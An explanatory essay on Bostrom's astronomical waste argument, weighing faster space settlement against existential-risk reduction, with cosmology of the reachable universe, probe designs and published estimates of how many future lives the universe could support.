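# Astronomical waste: is it better to reach the stars sooner or more safely?

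## What does the astronomical waste argument say?

The astronomical waste argument starts from the observation that nearly all the energy stars give off in the reachable universe benefits no one, though a sufficiently advanced civilisation could use it to support an enormous population living good lives. Each year of delay in settling space therefore seems to lose the potential lives that the year's energy could have supported. In *Astronomical Waste*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated the size of this loss. He then argued that even such a vast loss does not justify sacrificing safety for speed, because failing to settle space at all would lose far more.

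Bostrom first argues that even a one-second delay in colonizing space loses so many potential lives that speeding up technology looks like the best thing anyone could do. He then compares the loss from delay with the loss from never colonizing space at all, and concludes that anyone persuaded by the case for speed should work on safety instead.

He addresses both steps mainly to utilitarians who hold the total view, which says that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. A world of ten billion happy people is then better than a world of five billion, even though people in both worlds are equally happy. This is why the loss can be measured by counting people who might have lived.

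### Counting the lives

Like Bostrom, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković (2002) made an estimate, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance*. Mark Walker (2002), in *Practical Cosmology Symposium*, announced Bostrom's and Ćirković's papers as the first two in an online symposium in the journal he edited.

Ćirković supposes that humanity will one day use all the energy of the Local or Virgo Supercluster, the large grouping of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. Until then, its stars radiate at least a trillion (10¹²) times the sun's output into space unused. Processing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, which is smaller at lower temperatures. Ćirković assumes computers almost as cold as the background radiation of the universe, which is at 2.73 kelvin. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, the longer version of his paper, calculates that a century of starlight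 would provide enough energy to process 5 × 10⁷⁰ × q bits, where q is the share of the available energy that the civilisation turns into computation. He sets q at 0.1 and divides by 10²³ bits, a figure for the complexity of one human being that he takes from earlier work on the physics of life. This gives a loss of 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes for each century of delay.

Bostrom cites this figure and declines to build on it. Ćirković had offered it as a lower limit, yet he reached it by supposing that a civilisation could compute at close to the physical optimum, which no known technology comes anywhere near. A lower limit ought to rest on modest assumptions. (Bostrom is a little hard on him in one respect. He describes the estimate as putting all the lost entropy to productive use, when Ćirković counted only a tenth of the energy.)

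Ćirković's estimate has a further problem, which Bostrom does not raise. The figure of 10²³ bits is the entropy that a human body produces in about one second of awareness, at 200 watts and 300 kelvin, so dividing by it gives seconds of human experience, not lifetimes. An eighty-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds, so the same starlight would support about 2 × 10³⁷ lifetimes per century. That is still very large, but a couple of billion times smaller than the number Ćirković printed.

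Bostrom's own method is simpler. He counts the stars in the supercluster, multiplies by the computing power that a civilisation could run on each, and divides by the computing power that one human mind needs:

10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second per star ÷ 10¹⁷ operations per second per brain = 10³⁸ minds

These minds would all run at the same time. Bostrom's figures imply, though he does not say so, that each would live for about a century, so a century of delay would mean 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

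The inputs differ a good deal in quality. The 10⁴² figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury about computers that would use a star's entire energy output. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* describes it as a rough estimate for a machine with about the mass of a large planet. The figure depends on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery assembled atom by atom, and the kind required exists only in design studies.

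The estimate for the brain is better supported. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. He treated this as close to an upper limit because the brain seems to duplicate much of its own work. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by extrapolating from the retina, whose function engineers know how to copy. Moravec's figure would raise the estimated number of lives a thousandfold, so Bostrom's is the more conservative choice here.

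A reader may also doubt that a simulated brain would be a person with experiences that matter. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate that counts only biological humans. He assumes, without citing a source, that an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, somewhat more than the Earth does now. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would forgo over 10¹³ lives. The two estimates differ by about fifteen orders of magnitude, which would discredit them in most subjects, but Bostrom argues that the exact numbers do not matter, only that they are huge. Even the smaller estimate implies that each second of delay forgoes more than a thousand times the Earth's present population.

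The case for speed is therefore that anything that brings settlement forward by one second, whether a new technology or slightly faster economic growth, would add at least ten trillion lives, and few charities could do as much good.

### What the argument takes for granted

The estimate turns into a measure of lost value only with the help of several premises, and Bostrom states most of them openly.

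He assumes that the lives would be worth living. He considers this a modest assumption, because people commonly think that most present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could surely provide the minimum conditions for a good life. But it might not be willing to provide them. If the settlers created great numbers of miserable beings, the same multiplication would yield an astronomical harm.

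Bostrom also assumes that value adds up across people, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are already happy. The argument also works for someone who values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that these goods add up too. Bostrom allows that some goods do not, such as diversity, which may grow more slowly as the population rises, but his argument requires only that some significant part of the good keeps adding up.

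One premise of the argument is that later lives count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom is right that the conclusion could survive some discounting of the future, but it can't survive much. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a life ten thousand years from now has about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the weight of a life today. If settlement were that far off, the discount would cancel out even the larger of his two estimates.

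The argument requires that the resources would otherwise go unused. If another civilisation would have settled the same stars, a human delay might waste little or nothing. Ćirković assumes outright that humanity is the first technological civilisation in the supercluster. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he considers only the supercluster, a small part of what humanity might settle, because the larger the region, the less certain it is that nobody else will have got there first.

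Finally, settlement has to be feasible, and a delay now has to push back the whole process. Ćirković is more explicit about this than Bostrom. He supposes that colonisation will follow essentially the same path whenever it begins, so later generations cannot make up for a century's delay by expanding faster. If only part of the supercluster could be reached, he would scale the loss down in proportion.

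Doubts about these premises do not all do the same damage. Suppose Bostrom has overestimated the number of usable stars, or the power of future computers, by a factor of a million. The loss is still enormous. Rejecting one of the moral premises is another matter, because a person who sees no value in creating extra people will not be impressed by 10²⁹ of them any more than by ten. (Bostrom sets aside one complication entirely, the possibility that our actions affect infinitely many people, in which case it is unclear how to add anything up.)

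### Why safety comes before speed

The argument so far assumes that settlement will happen and considers only when. But it may never happen, so Bostrom turns to expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning £1,000 has an expected value of £10. Someone who wants to maximise the expected number of good lives has to consider the chance that those lives will exist as well as the date of settlement.

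Existential risk threatens that chance. It is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if civilisation recovered afterwards.

Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone now alive could cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay would therefore waste a tiny fraction of the future, compared with nearly all of it in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that for utilitarians who hold the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

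The number of lives the future could hold does not affect Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed, because both act on the same future. Whether that future holds 10³⁰ lives or 10⁵⁰, a given delay removes the same small fraction of it. The number does matter in his case for speed, where he compares faster technology with other good causes, such as relieving poverty. A critic who cut the estimate a billionfold would therefore weaken the case for caring about space settlement without changing the ranking.

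The ranking depends on our being able to reduce the risk. Bostrom claims that if our actions have even the slightest effect on the probability of eventual settlement, that effect outweighs their effect on its timing. He gives no evidence in the paper about which actions lower the risk, or by how much.

If expanding into space made humanity safer, someone who put safety first would have reason to want it soon. Ćirković, who also considered existential risk, argued that civilisations that have not yet spread into space are more exposed to catastrophe, which is a further reason to start early. This is a serious point, and Bostrom's second step does not rule it out. Ćirković also warned that too cautious an approach to colonisation might forfeit a substantial fraction of all the experience humanity could ever have. His own estimate does not support that warning as far as delay is concerned, because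 he calculates only how much a century of starlight could support and never compares it with the total.

Some people reject the total view and hold a person-affecting view instead. In the sense relevant here, this means that only the good of people who exist or will exist anyway counts, and creating extra people adds nothing. A couple who decide not to have a child have not made things worse for that child, because the child does not exist. Bostrom accepts that his conclusion changes for people who hold this view. They have to weigh speed against safety, because people alive now will benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives within their lifetimes.

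### Delay and failure

The waste in Bostrom's title is the energy lost while humanity gets ready to use it, and his subtitle, *The Opportunity Cost of Delayed Technological Development*, refers to that delay. Later writers often use the phrase for something other than delay. *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources), gives several examples. Carl Shulman wrote of the astronomical waste to expect from an asteroid impact that wiped out humanity, and Siebe Rozendal called extinction itself an astronomical waste, though extinction would prevent settlement rather than delay it.

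The editors suggest using "astronomical waste" for the value lost because humanity settles the reachable universe later than it could have, and "astronomical stakes" for the value lost if humanity never settles it, or settles it badly. Bostrom gave a talk titled *Astronomical stakes* in 2015.

In practice, the waste and the stakes can change independently. A hundred-year halt to all work on spaceflight would add to the waste but leave the stakes unchanged, as long as settlement afterwards was just as safe and went just as well. A project that reached the stars a century early but filled them with lives of little worth would involve hardly any delay, but would lose most of what Bostrom's argument is meant to protect.

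## How much of the universe can be reached, and how fast is that shrinking?

Bostrom counted only the stars of a single supercluster. A civilisation able to travel between galaxies could go much further, but not indefinitely far, because the universe's expansion is accelerating. Beyond a certain distance, galaxies recede so fast that nothing sent from Earth today would ever reach them. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and that about three become unreachable each year.

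### Why light cannot reach everything

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Ord compares them to marks on a rubber band, which keep their places on the band but move farther apart as it stretches. The scale factor, a(t), is the size of space at time t relative to its size now. It equals 1 today, was close to 0 at the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago, and will reach 2 when the distances between remote galaxies have doubled.

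Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together, so they do not grow as the space around them expands. The Milky Way is one of 55 galaxies in the Local Group, which will stay together however far everything else recedes.

For galaxies outside the Local Group, cosmologists often use comoving distance, which is ordinary distance divided by the scale factor (defined as 1 today). A galaxy 10 billion light years away today will be 20 billion light years away when the scale factor is 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years.

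Light crosses one light year of ordinary space per year. When the scale factor is 2, that amounts to only half a comoving light year, and when it is 10, to a tenth. The comoving distance that a light signal sent today can ever cover is therefore

distance = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the infinite future

This sum is finite or infinite depending on how fast a(t) grows. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, the growth eventually becomes exponential because dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and drives the acceleration, has a constant density. Cosmic distances will then double about every 12 billion years.

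If cosmic distances doubled every 12 billion years, starting today, light leaving now would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years, then half as far in each 12-billion-year period as in the one before. It would never cover more than 17.3 billion in total. The true limit is 16.5 billion light years, because matter still adds to the expansion rate and space is currently expanding a little faster than this.

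Ord calls the sphere of that radius around the Earth the affectable universe. It contains everything that a signal sent now at light speed could ever reach. The sphere extends slightly beyond 14.4 billion light years, the distance past which galaxies recede faster than light. Contrary to a common assumption, light sent now can still reach some of these galaxies, because space also expands behind the ray, so its distance from Earth can grow by more than one light year per year.

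### Seeing further than we can go

The observable universe is much larger than the reachable universe, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. Light from the Big Bang has had 13.8 billion years to get here, and it covered a lot of comoving distance early on, when space had expanded less. Adding the radius of the reachable universe gives 62.9 billion light years, the greatest comoving distance that light can ever cover. Light has already covered about three quarters of that distance.

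Less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe are still affectable, because the affectable universe has 36 per cent of the observable universe's radius and so less than 5 per cent of its volume. Using a published estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, Ord calculates that there are 400 billion galaxies in the observable universe and 17.5 billion in the affectable universe. He rounds the second figure to 20 billion because the count is so uncertain. Astronomers may have missed a great many small, faint galaxies.

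A traveller at light speed who wanted to return, or even to send a message home, could go only 8.2 billion light years, half as far as one who did neither. About 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Settlers in most of the galaxies that humanity could reach would therefore lose contact with the Earth for good.

### What happens at lower speeds

A spacecraft that keeps up a steady fraction of light speed can cover that same fraction of the comoving distance that light can. The volume within reach grows with the cube of this distance, so a craft travelling at 10 per cent of light speed could reach a thousandth of the volume that light can, containing about 20 million galaxies. A craft slower than about 0.2 per cent of light speed could not escape the Milky Way's gravity.

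The expansion of space reduces the momentum of anything that travels through it, so a coasting probe gradually slows down relative to the galaxies it passes and could lose as much as half of its range. Ord suggests that a probe could maintain its speed by breaking a long journey into shorter trips and accelerating again at the start of each one.

### Could anyone build the probes?

Ord's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), argued in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation able to travel between stars could also launch probes towards every galaxy within range, using only a few hours of the sun's energy.

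They include technologies that do not exist yet, assuming that humans will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task they can perform. The project begins with machines that mine Mercury and turn about half of it into mirrors and collectors orbiting the sun. Each new collector powers further mining, so growth is roughly exponential, and on their assumptions the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years. The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, so the probes do not need to carry fuel for the launch.

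The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and whatever else the settlers need. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams. They argue partly from nature, since a one-gram acorn can build a large structure from local materials, and partly from data storage, since the data would take up only a few grams at the density of DNA. They also consider an upper limit of 500 tons, from an earlier design that used much more conservative technology.

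Most of a probe's mass is fuel for stopping. The calculations cover three kinds of rocket for this, each suited to a different speed. The energy column shows how long the collectors would have to gather the sun's whole output, at one-third efficiency, to launch probes to every galaxy in range.

| Rocket for braking | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass per probe | Greatest comoving distance | Galaxies in range | Energy, as collecting time |
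|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Their galaxy counts include only bright galaxies, which is one reason they are lower than Ord's. The table also shows how much reach probes lose by coasting. Raising the speed from 50 to 99 per cent of the speed of light increases the number of reachable galaxies 36-fold. The cube rule alone would give a factor of about eight, but slower probes lose a larger share of their speed to expansion.

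Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy instead of hopping from one galaxy to the next. It then launches a second wave of probes to the surrounding stars.

Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies as the weakest parts of the design. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially as its engine becomes less efficient. They assume fission engines at 90 per cent of the theoretical maximum, and say that current reactor designs could reach over 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, by their formula, each fission probe would need about 3,500 tonnes of fuel instead of 35. The launch would then use two days of sunlight rather than half an hour, which hardly matters to a civilisation with that much power. A more serious problem is that the engine has to keep working while the probe shrinks from tonnes to grams, and a fission chain reaction stops when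 too little fuel is left. A heavier payload would ease that problem.

Dust is a more serious problem. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. They calculate that about one probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, so they propose sending 40 to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. With ten times as much dust, the same formula gives hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy, and they accept that even leaving the Local Group would become problematic.

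The calculation also assumes that a coasting probe exposes only one square centimetre to the dust ahead. This is hard to picture for the fission probe, because 35 tonnes of solid uranium that thin would form a rod about 18 kilometres long. A wider probe would need some kind of shield, which the paper mentions but leaves out of the design.

Their argument that there is enough energy is much stronger than their argument that the machine would work. Even with 500-ton replicators, the three designs would need between about 900 and 11,400 years of sunlight, a short time compared with the age of a galaxy. But nobody has shown that a small device could lie inert for billions of years, brake from half the speed of light and then rebuild an industrial civilisation from an asteroid. Shorter hops between galaxies would reduce the time a device has to lie inert, but would slow the spread somewhat.

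### What a year of delay costs

The comoving radius of the affectable universe is about 16.5 billion light years and shrinks by about one light year per year. Since volume goes with the cube of the radius, the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius lost, or about 1 in 5.5 billion. *The precipice* (Ord 2020) gives it as "about one part in five billion", as does his later paper.

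The affectable universe contains 17.5 billion galaxies and loses one part in 5.5 billion each year, which is about three galaxies a year. Using the rounded figures of 20 billion and 5 billion gives four instead. Three is an average, since galaxies bound together in a group or cluster leave the affectable universe together.

If the value of the future is proportional to the number of galaxies humanity can settle, this share is also the yearly loss rate λ, the fraction of the future's total value lost by one year of delay. Bostrom counted a different loss, the starlight that goes unused in galaxies that remain reachable.

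Ord works out what longer delays would cost:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The percentages are rounded; losing 1 part in 5.5 billion each year adds up to about 17 per cent over a billion years. By the last row, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group are still reachable. Ord cites other estimates that put this isolation 100 or 175 billion years from now.

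The same proportions hold, very nearly, for travel at any speed from 2 per cent of light speed upwards. A slow civilisation has fewer galaxies to lose, but it loses them at almost the same rate. (At 2 per cent of light speed the Local Group would be cut off sooner, in about 80 billion years.)

Quite small improvements would make up for long delays, even with three galaxies lost each year. Suppose engineers took 100 million years to raise the steady speed of spacecraft from 50 to 51 per cent of light speed. The wait would put about 2 per cent of the galaxies out of reach, but the faster craft could reach about 6 per cent more. Ord argues that a better chance of success, or a better use of each galaxy on arrival, could also make up for a delay.

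### What if dark energy is fading?

All these figures depend on dark energy keeping a constant density. Cosmologists describe the alternatives with a number w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. In ΛCDM, w is exactly −1. If w were instead fixed between −1 and −1/3, expansion would keep accelerating and the number of reachable galaxies would still be finite. A value above −1/3 would end the acceleration, and light could eventually reach any galaxy. If w were fixed below −1, space would expand to infinity in a finite time and tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms in what is known as the Big Rip.

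When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 per cent of −1. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) have since given reason to doubt that w is constant. Sound waves in the early universe left a preferred spacing between galaxies. DESI measures how large that spacing appears at different times in the past, which shows how fast space was expanding.

DESI's 2025 results used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. According to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, they favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ when combined with the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Adding supernova data gave between 2.8σ and 4.2σ, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 3σ result about once in 370 trials. Physicists usually require 5σ to claim a discovery.

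The DESI team fitted a simple formula:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here w₀ is the value of w today and wₐ describes how w changes. Cahill (2025), in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger*, quotes the best fit for one combination of data as w₀ = −0.752 and wₐ = −0.86. With these values, w was below −1 in the past and is now rising. If the formula continued to hold, w would rise above −1/3 once distances had grown by about half. Dark energy would then thin out, expansion would slow, and the affectable universe would have no edge.

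The fit is weak evidence for that. Observations cover only the past, when a was below 1, and no one has any evidence that w will rise without limit as a grows, as the formula implies.

More recent analyses have mostly weakened the evidence. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) reports that revised supernova data have reduced the significance to between 3.2σ and 3.4σ, though it still finds the evidence convincing. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) added a sharper measurement from hydrogen in the distant universe, and found 2.7σ with the microwave background and 3.2σ when supernovae were also included. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), from the separate Dark Energy Survey, combined that survey's full six years of data with DESI's and the microwave background. It found 3.0σ and reports a "weak preference" for change.

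Cosmologists disagree about how seriously to take this. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The review *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) also describes work that found no evidence of change.

Even if dark energy is changing, the data allow very different futures. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model in which the acceleration is temporary and expansion slows towards a standstill without reversing. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) fits a different model of decaying dark energy to the data and finds a 93.8 per cent preference for a future that may end in collapse, though that percentage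 holds only if the model is right. *Effective Phantom Dark Energy* (2026) explains that w having been below −1 for a while does not imply a Big Rip, because w would have to stay there.

If expansion slows for good, waiting a year puts no galaxy permanently out of reach, although stars keep burning in the meantime and much of the matter may have decayed before anyone arrives. A collapse or a Big Rip would instead limit the time available, and a year's delay would use up part of it. The one-in-5-billion figure therefore depends on ΛCDM, which remains the standard model but looks less secure than it did in 2021.

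Better data should arrive in 2027. Centrum.cz expects DESI's full five-year analysis, based on 47 million galaxies and quasars, that year. The first main set of images and catalogues from the European space telescope Euclid came out in November 2026, but the products needed for cosmology are scheduled for June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*).

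## How many lives could those resources support?

If dark energy keeps a constant density, about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Ord estimates that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, with an average mass about half that of the sun. Together these stars give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of light, as much as 10²⁰ suns, so the average star must be much dimmer than the sun.

Converting this power into a number of lives requires further assumptions about how much energy a civilisation could capture, how much each life needs and how long the supply would last. Estimates published since Bostrom's 2003 paper range from about 10¹³ to 10⁵⁸ lives.

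### How much energy is there?

Stars shine by fusing light atoms into heavier ones, which converts some of their mass into energy. Over its life, a star radiates less than 0.1 per cent of its mass as light. Most matter is not in stars, so starlight will release less than 0.001 per cent of the energy in all the matter within reach. Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at around 10⁷⁰ joules, of which 69 per cent is dark energy. On those figures, starlight could supply at most about 3 × 10⁶⁴ joules.

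Other methods might release much more energy. Matter spiralling into a black hole forms a hot disc and gives off 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, more than fifty times the share that stars convert. This happens in nature, but dismantling stars to feed a black hole and collecting the light is far beyond present engineering. The remaining sources are even more speculative. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, but physicists have very little idea how to interact usefully with dark matter, and the gas may be too thinly spread to gather. Nobody knows whether dark energy could be a source of power. If it could, it would far exceed every other source, because its total amount grows as space expands.

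These possibilities bear on Bostrom's case for speed, which counts unused starlight as the loss. A star that has been shining for billions of years still has nearly all its mass. Ord points out that for a civilisation able to release a few per cent of that mass as energy, the starlight lost before it arrived would be an insignificant part of its supply. The better the technology for extracting energy, the less this earlier loss matters.

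### How much computing would the energy buy?

Estimates of digital lives also depend on how much computing each joule can do. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information:

energy per bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin and ln 2 is about 0.69. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one. Under the laws of thermodynamics, disorder must increase by a matching amount somewhere else, so the computer has to give off heat. The colder its surroundings, the less heat it has to give off.

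At 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the background radiation, erasing a bit takes at least about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. A star like the sun gives out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for at most about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second. Bostrom's 2003 estimate assumed 10⁴² operations per second for each star. One operation may erase several bits, so the two figures measure slightly different things, but his assumption was still millions of times below the limit.

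No computer could quite reach 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ erasures per second, because it has to be warmer than the sky around it to lose heat into space. At 5.4 kelvin, twice the temperature of the background, it could erase half as many bits per second, and to shed a star's worth of heat it would need the surface of a sphere nearly 190 times as wide as Neptune's orbit. At room temperature, a sphere slightly larger than the orbit of Mars would be enough, and the limit would still be about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ erasures per second.

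Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle avoid most of the cost. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could perform up to 10⁵¹ operations per second, more than Landauer's limit would allow for a whole star. Lloyd's figure is a limit on how fast matter can change from one state to another, and includes no charge for clearing memory. (Waiting for the universe to cool would also make erasure cheaper.)

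### The estimates since 2003

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, replaced his earlier estimates with two much larger ones. For biological humans, he supposes that one star in ten has a planet that people could live on or make habitable, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives per planet:

10²⁰ stars × 1/10 × 10¹⁶ lives per planet = 10³⁵ lives

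*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a later paper (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), puts the number of stars within reach at 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, assuming nobody else has settled them. Bostrom considers 10³⁵ lives far too low an estimate because settlers could build artificial habitats, such as huge rotating cylinders with people living on the inside, which would hold many more people than planets can.

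For digital minds, Bostrom supposes that collectors around each star power computers running close to Landauer's limit. All the accessible stars together would then provide at least 10⁸⁵ operations over their lifetimes. If simulating a human mind for a hundred years takes 10²⁷ operations, that is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. Each star would provide 10⁶⁵ operations, or about 10⁴⁷ per second if it shines for 30 billion years. This rate is 100,000 times what Bostrom assumed in 2003, and roughly what Landauer's limit allows at room temperature. In 2003 he declined to build on Ćirković's estimate because it assumed computing near the physical optimum. His later estimate assumes much the same, although at a less favourable temperature.

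In *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), written for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Toby Newberry objected that Bostrom had estimated how many people could exist rather than how many to expect. Newberry works through several scenarios. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth for a million years, the estimated natural lifespan of the species, with 11 billion people in each century. In the larger ones, the population grows in proportion to the available sunlight. Newberry assumes that digital minds use 20 watts each, about as much as a human brain, and get 1 per cent of the starlight.

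In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) start from most of Newberry's scenarios. They then choose three much lower numbers as expected values, so that readers who distrust talk of settling galaxies can still follow their argument.

| Estimate | Main assumptions | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence*, biological | A billion people for a billion years at one star in ten | 10³⁵ possible |
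| *Superintelligence*, digital | All the light of 10²⁰ stars, 10²⁷ operations per life | 10⁵⁸ possible |
| Newberry, Earth only | 11 billion people per century for a million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Newberry, Solar System | Billions of years of sunlight | 10²⁷ biological, 10³⁰ digital |
| Newberry, Milky Way | At least 100 billion stars for trillions of years | 10³⁶ biological, 10⁴⁵ digital |
| Newberry, affectable universe | Billions of galaxies for about as long | 10⁴⁵ biological, 10⁵⁴ digital |
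| Greaves and MacAskill, main | Some chance of wide settlement or digital minds | 10²⁴ expected |
| Greaves and MacAskill, low | One chance in a billion of settling the Solar System, and nothing larger | 10¹⁸ expected |
| Greaves and MacAskill, restricted | Earth only, no digital minds | 10¹⁴ expected |

The notes to MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* give a still more cautious figure. A population a tenth the size of today's, surviving for a million years, would live a total of 7.75 × 10¹⁴ years, or about 10¹³ lives of ordinary length.

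Some of Newberry's arithmetic is wrong. The Solar System scenario has room for 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people at a time. Multiplying by the Milky Way's 100 billion stars yields 2 × 10³⁰, but Newberry gives 10²⁵, and the error carries over into the biological figure for the affectable universe. Greaves and MacAskill repeat the Milky Way figure, but the correct, larger number would have strengthened their case.

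Another mistake makes the estimate too high rather than too low. Newberry multiplies the sun's present output by trillions of years, but stars that last that long are far dimmer than the sun. On Ord's totals, 1 per cent of all starlight would support at most about 5 × 10⁵¹ digital lives at 20 watts each, not 10⁵⁴.

### Why the numbers differ so much

Estimates of how many lives those resources could support depend most on how large a region is settled and whether its people are biological or digital. Newberry's estimate of the digital population is 10²¹ times larger for the affectable universe than for the Solar System. Replacing biological people with digital ones multiplies the population of the Solar System by 10⁴. In *Superintelligence*, the same change multiplies the number of lives by 10²³, but much of that increase arises because the biological estimate covers only a few inhabited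 planets, while the digital estimate uses the entire energy output of the stars.

The assumed duration ranges from a million years on Earth to around ten trillion years in the galaxy, which can change the number of lives by up to seven orders of magnitude. Estimates of the computing one mind requires differ by a factor of about 3,000, from Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second to the 3 × 10¹⁷ implied by Bostrom's later figure.

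Two estimates can also come out fairly close because differences in their assumptions partly cancel out, as with Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives and Newberry's 10⁵⁴. Bostrom assumes that each mind uses about a thousandth of a watt and that all the starlight is available, while Newberry assumes 20 watts per mind and a hundredth of the starlight. Bostrom's estimate therefore has around a million times as many minds per star, but Newberry's includes more stars and a much longer duration, which makes up part of the difference.

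All the larger digital estimates also require enclosing stars in solar collectors (Dyson spheres). Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people who predict such projects should think harder about what it takes to build one.

### What could exist and what to expect

Bostrom's figure of "at least" 10⁵⁸ lives is a cautious estimate of a maximum. He thinks a mature civilisation with all those stars could support at least that many people, but he doesn't say there how likely such a civilisation is. To get an expected number, multiply the figure by the chance that humanity survives, develops the technology, reaches the stars and chooses to fill them with minds.

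The largest scenario that anyone takes at all seriously tends to determine the expected number of future lives, even if that scenario is unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 per cent chance of having no future only halves the expected number. But if we expect 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold.

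This makes the expected number very hard to estimate. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10³⁰ lives, but even a one-in-a-billion chance of the largest scenario in the table would contribute 10⁴⁵ by itself. Newberry also considers an extreme sceptic, who allows one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System, no chance of going further and almost no role for digital people. Newberry gives an expected 10²⁸ lives for this sceptic, but the report's own inputs imply about 10²³, slightly below the 10²⁴ that Greaves and MacAskill regard as the minimum for any reasonable estimate. The expected number can be no more reliable than the estimated chance of settling the galaxy, and nobody has a good method for deciding whether that chance is one in ten or one in a billion.

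The number of future lives affects some comparisons, though not the ranking of safety above speed. Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on pandemic preparedness with buying malaria bednets, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. If the future holds an expected 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent on preparedness adds about 200 million expected lives. If it holds 10¹⁴, $100 adds 0.02, slightly fewer than the bednets save.

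The physicist Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument is an attempt to rule out enormous futures using probability alone. It treats each of us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live, which gives us only a 10 per cent chance of being among the first tenth. About 100 billion people have been born so far, so by this reasoning there is a 90 per cent chance that the total will stay below a trillion, and about a one in ten trillion chance that it will exceed 10²⁴.

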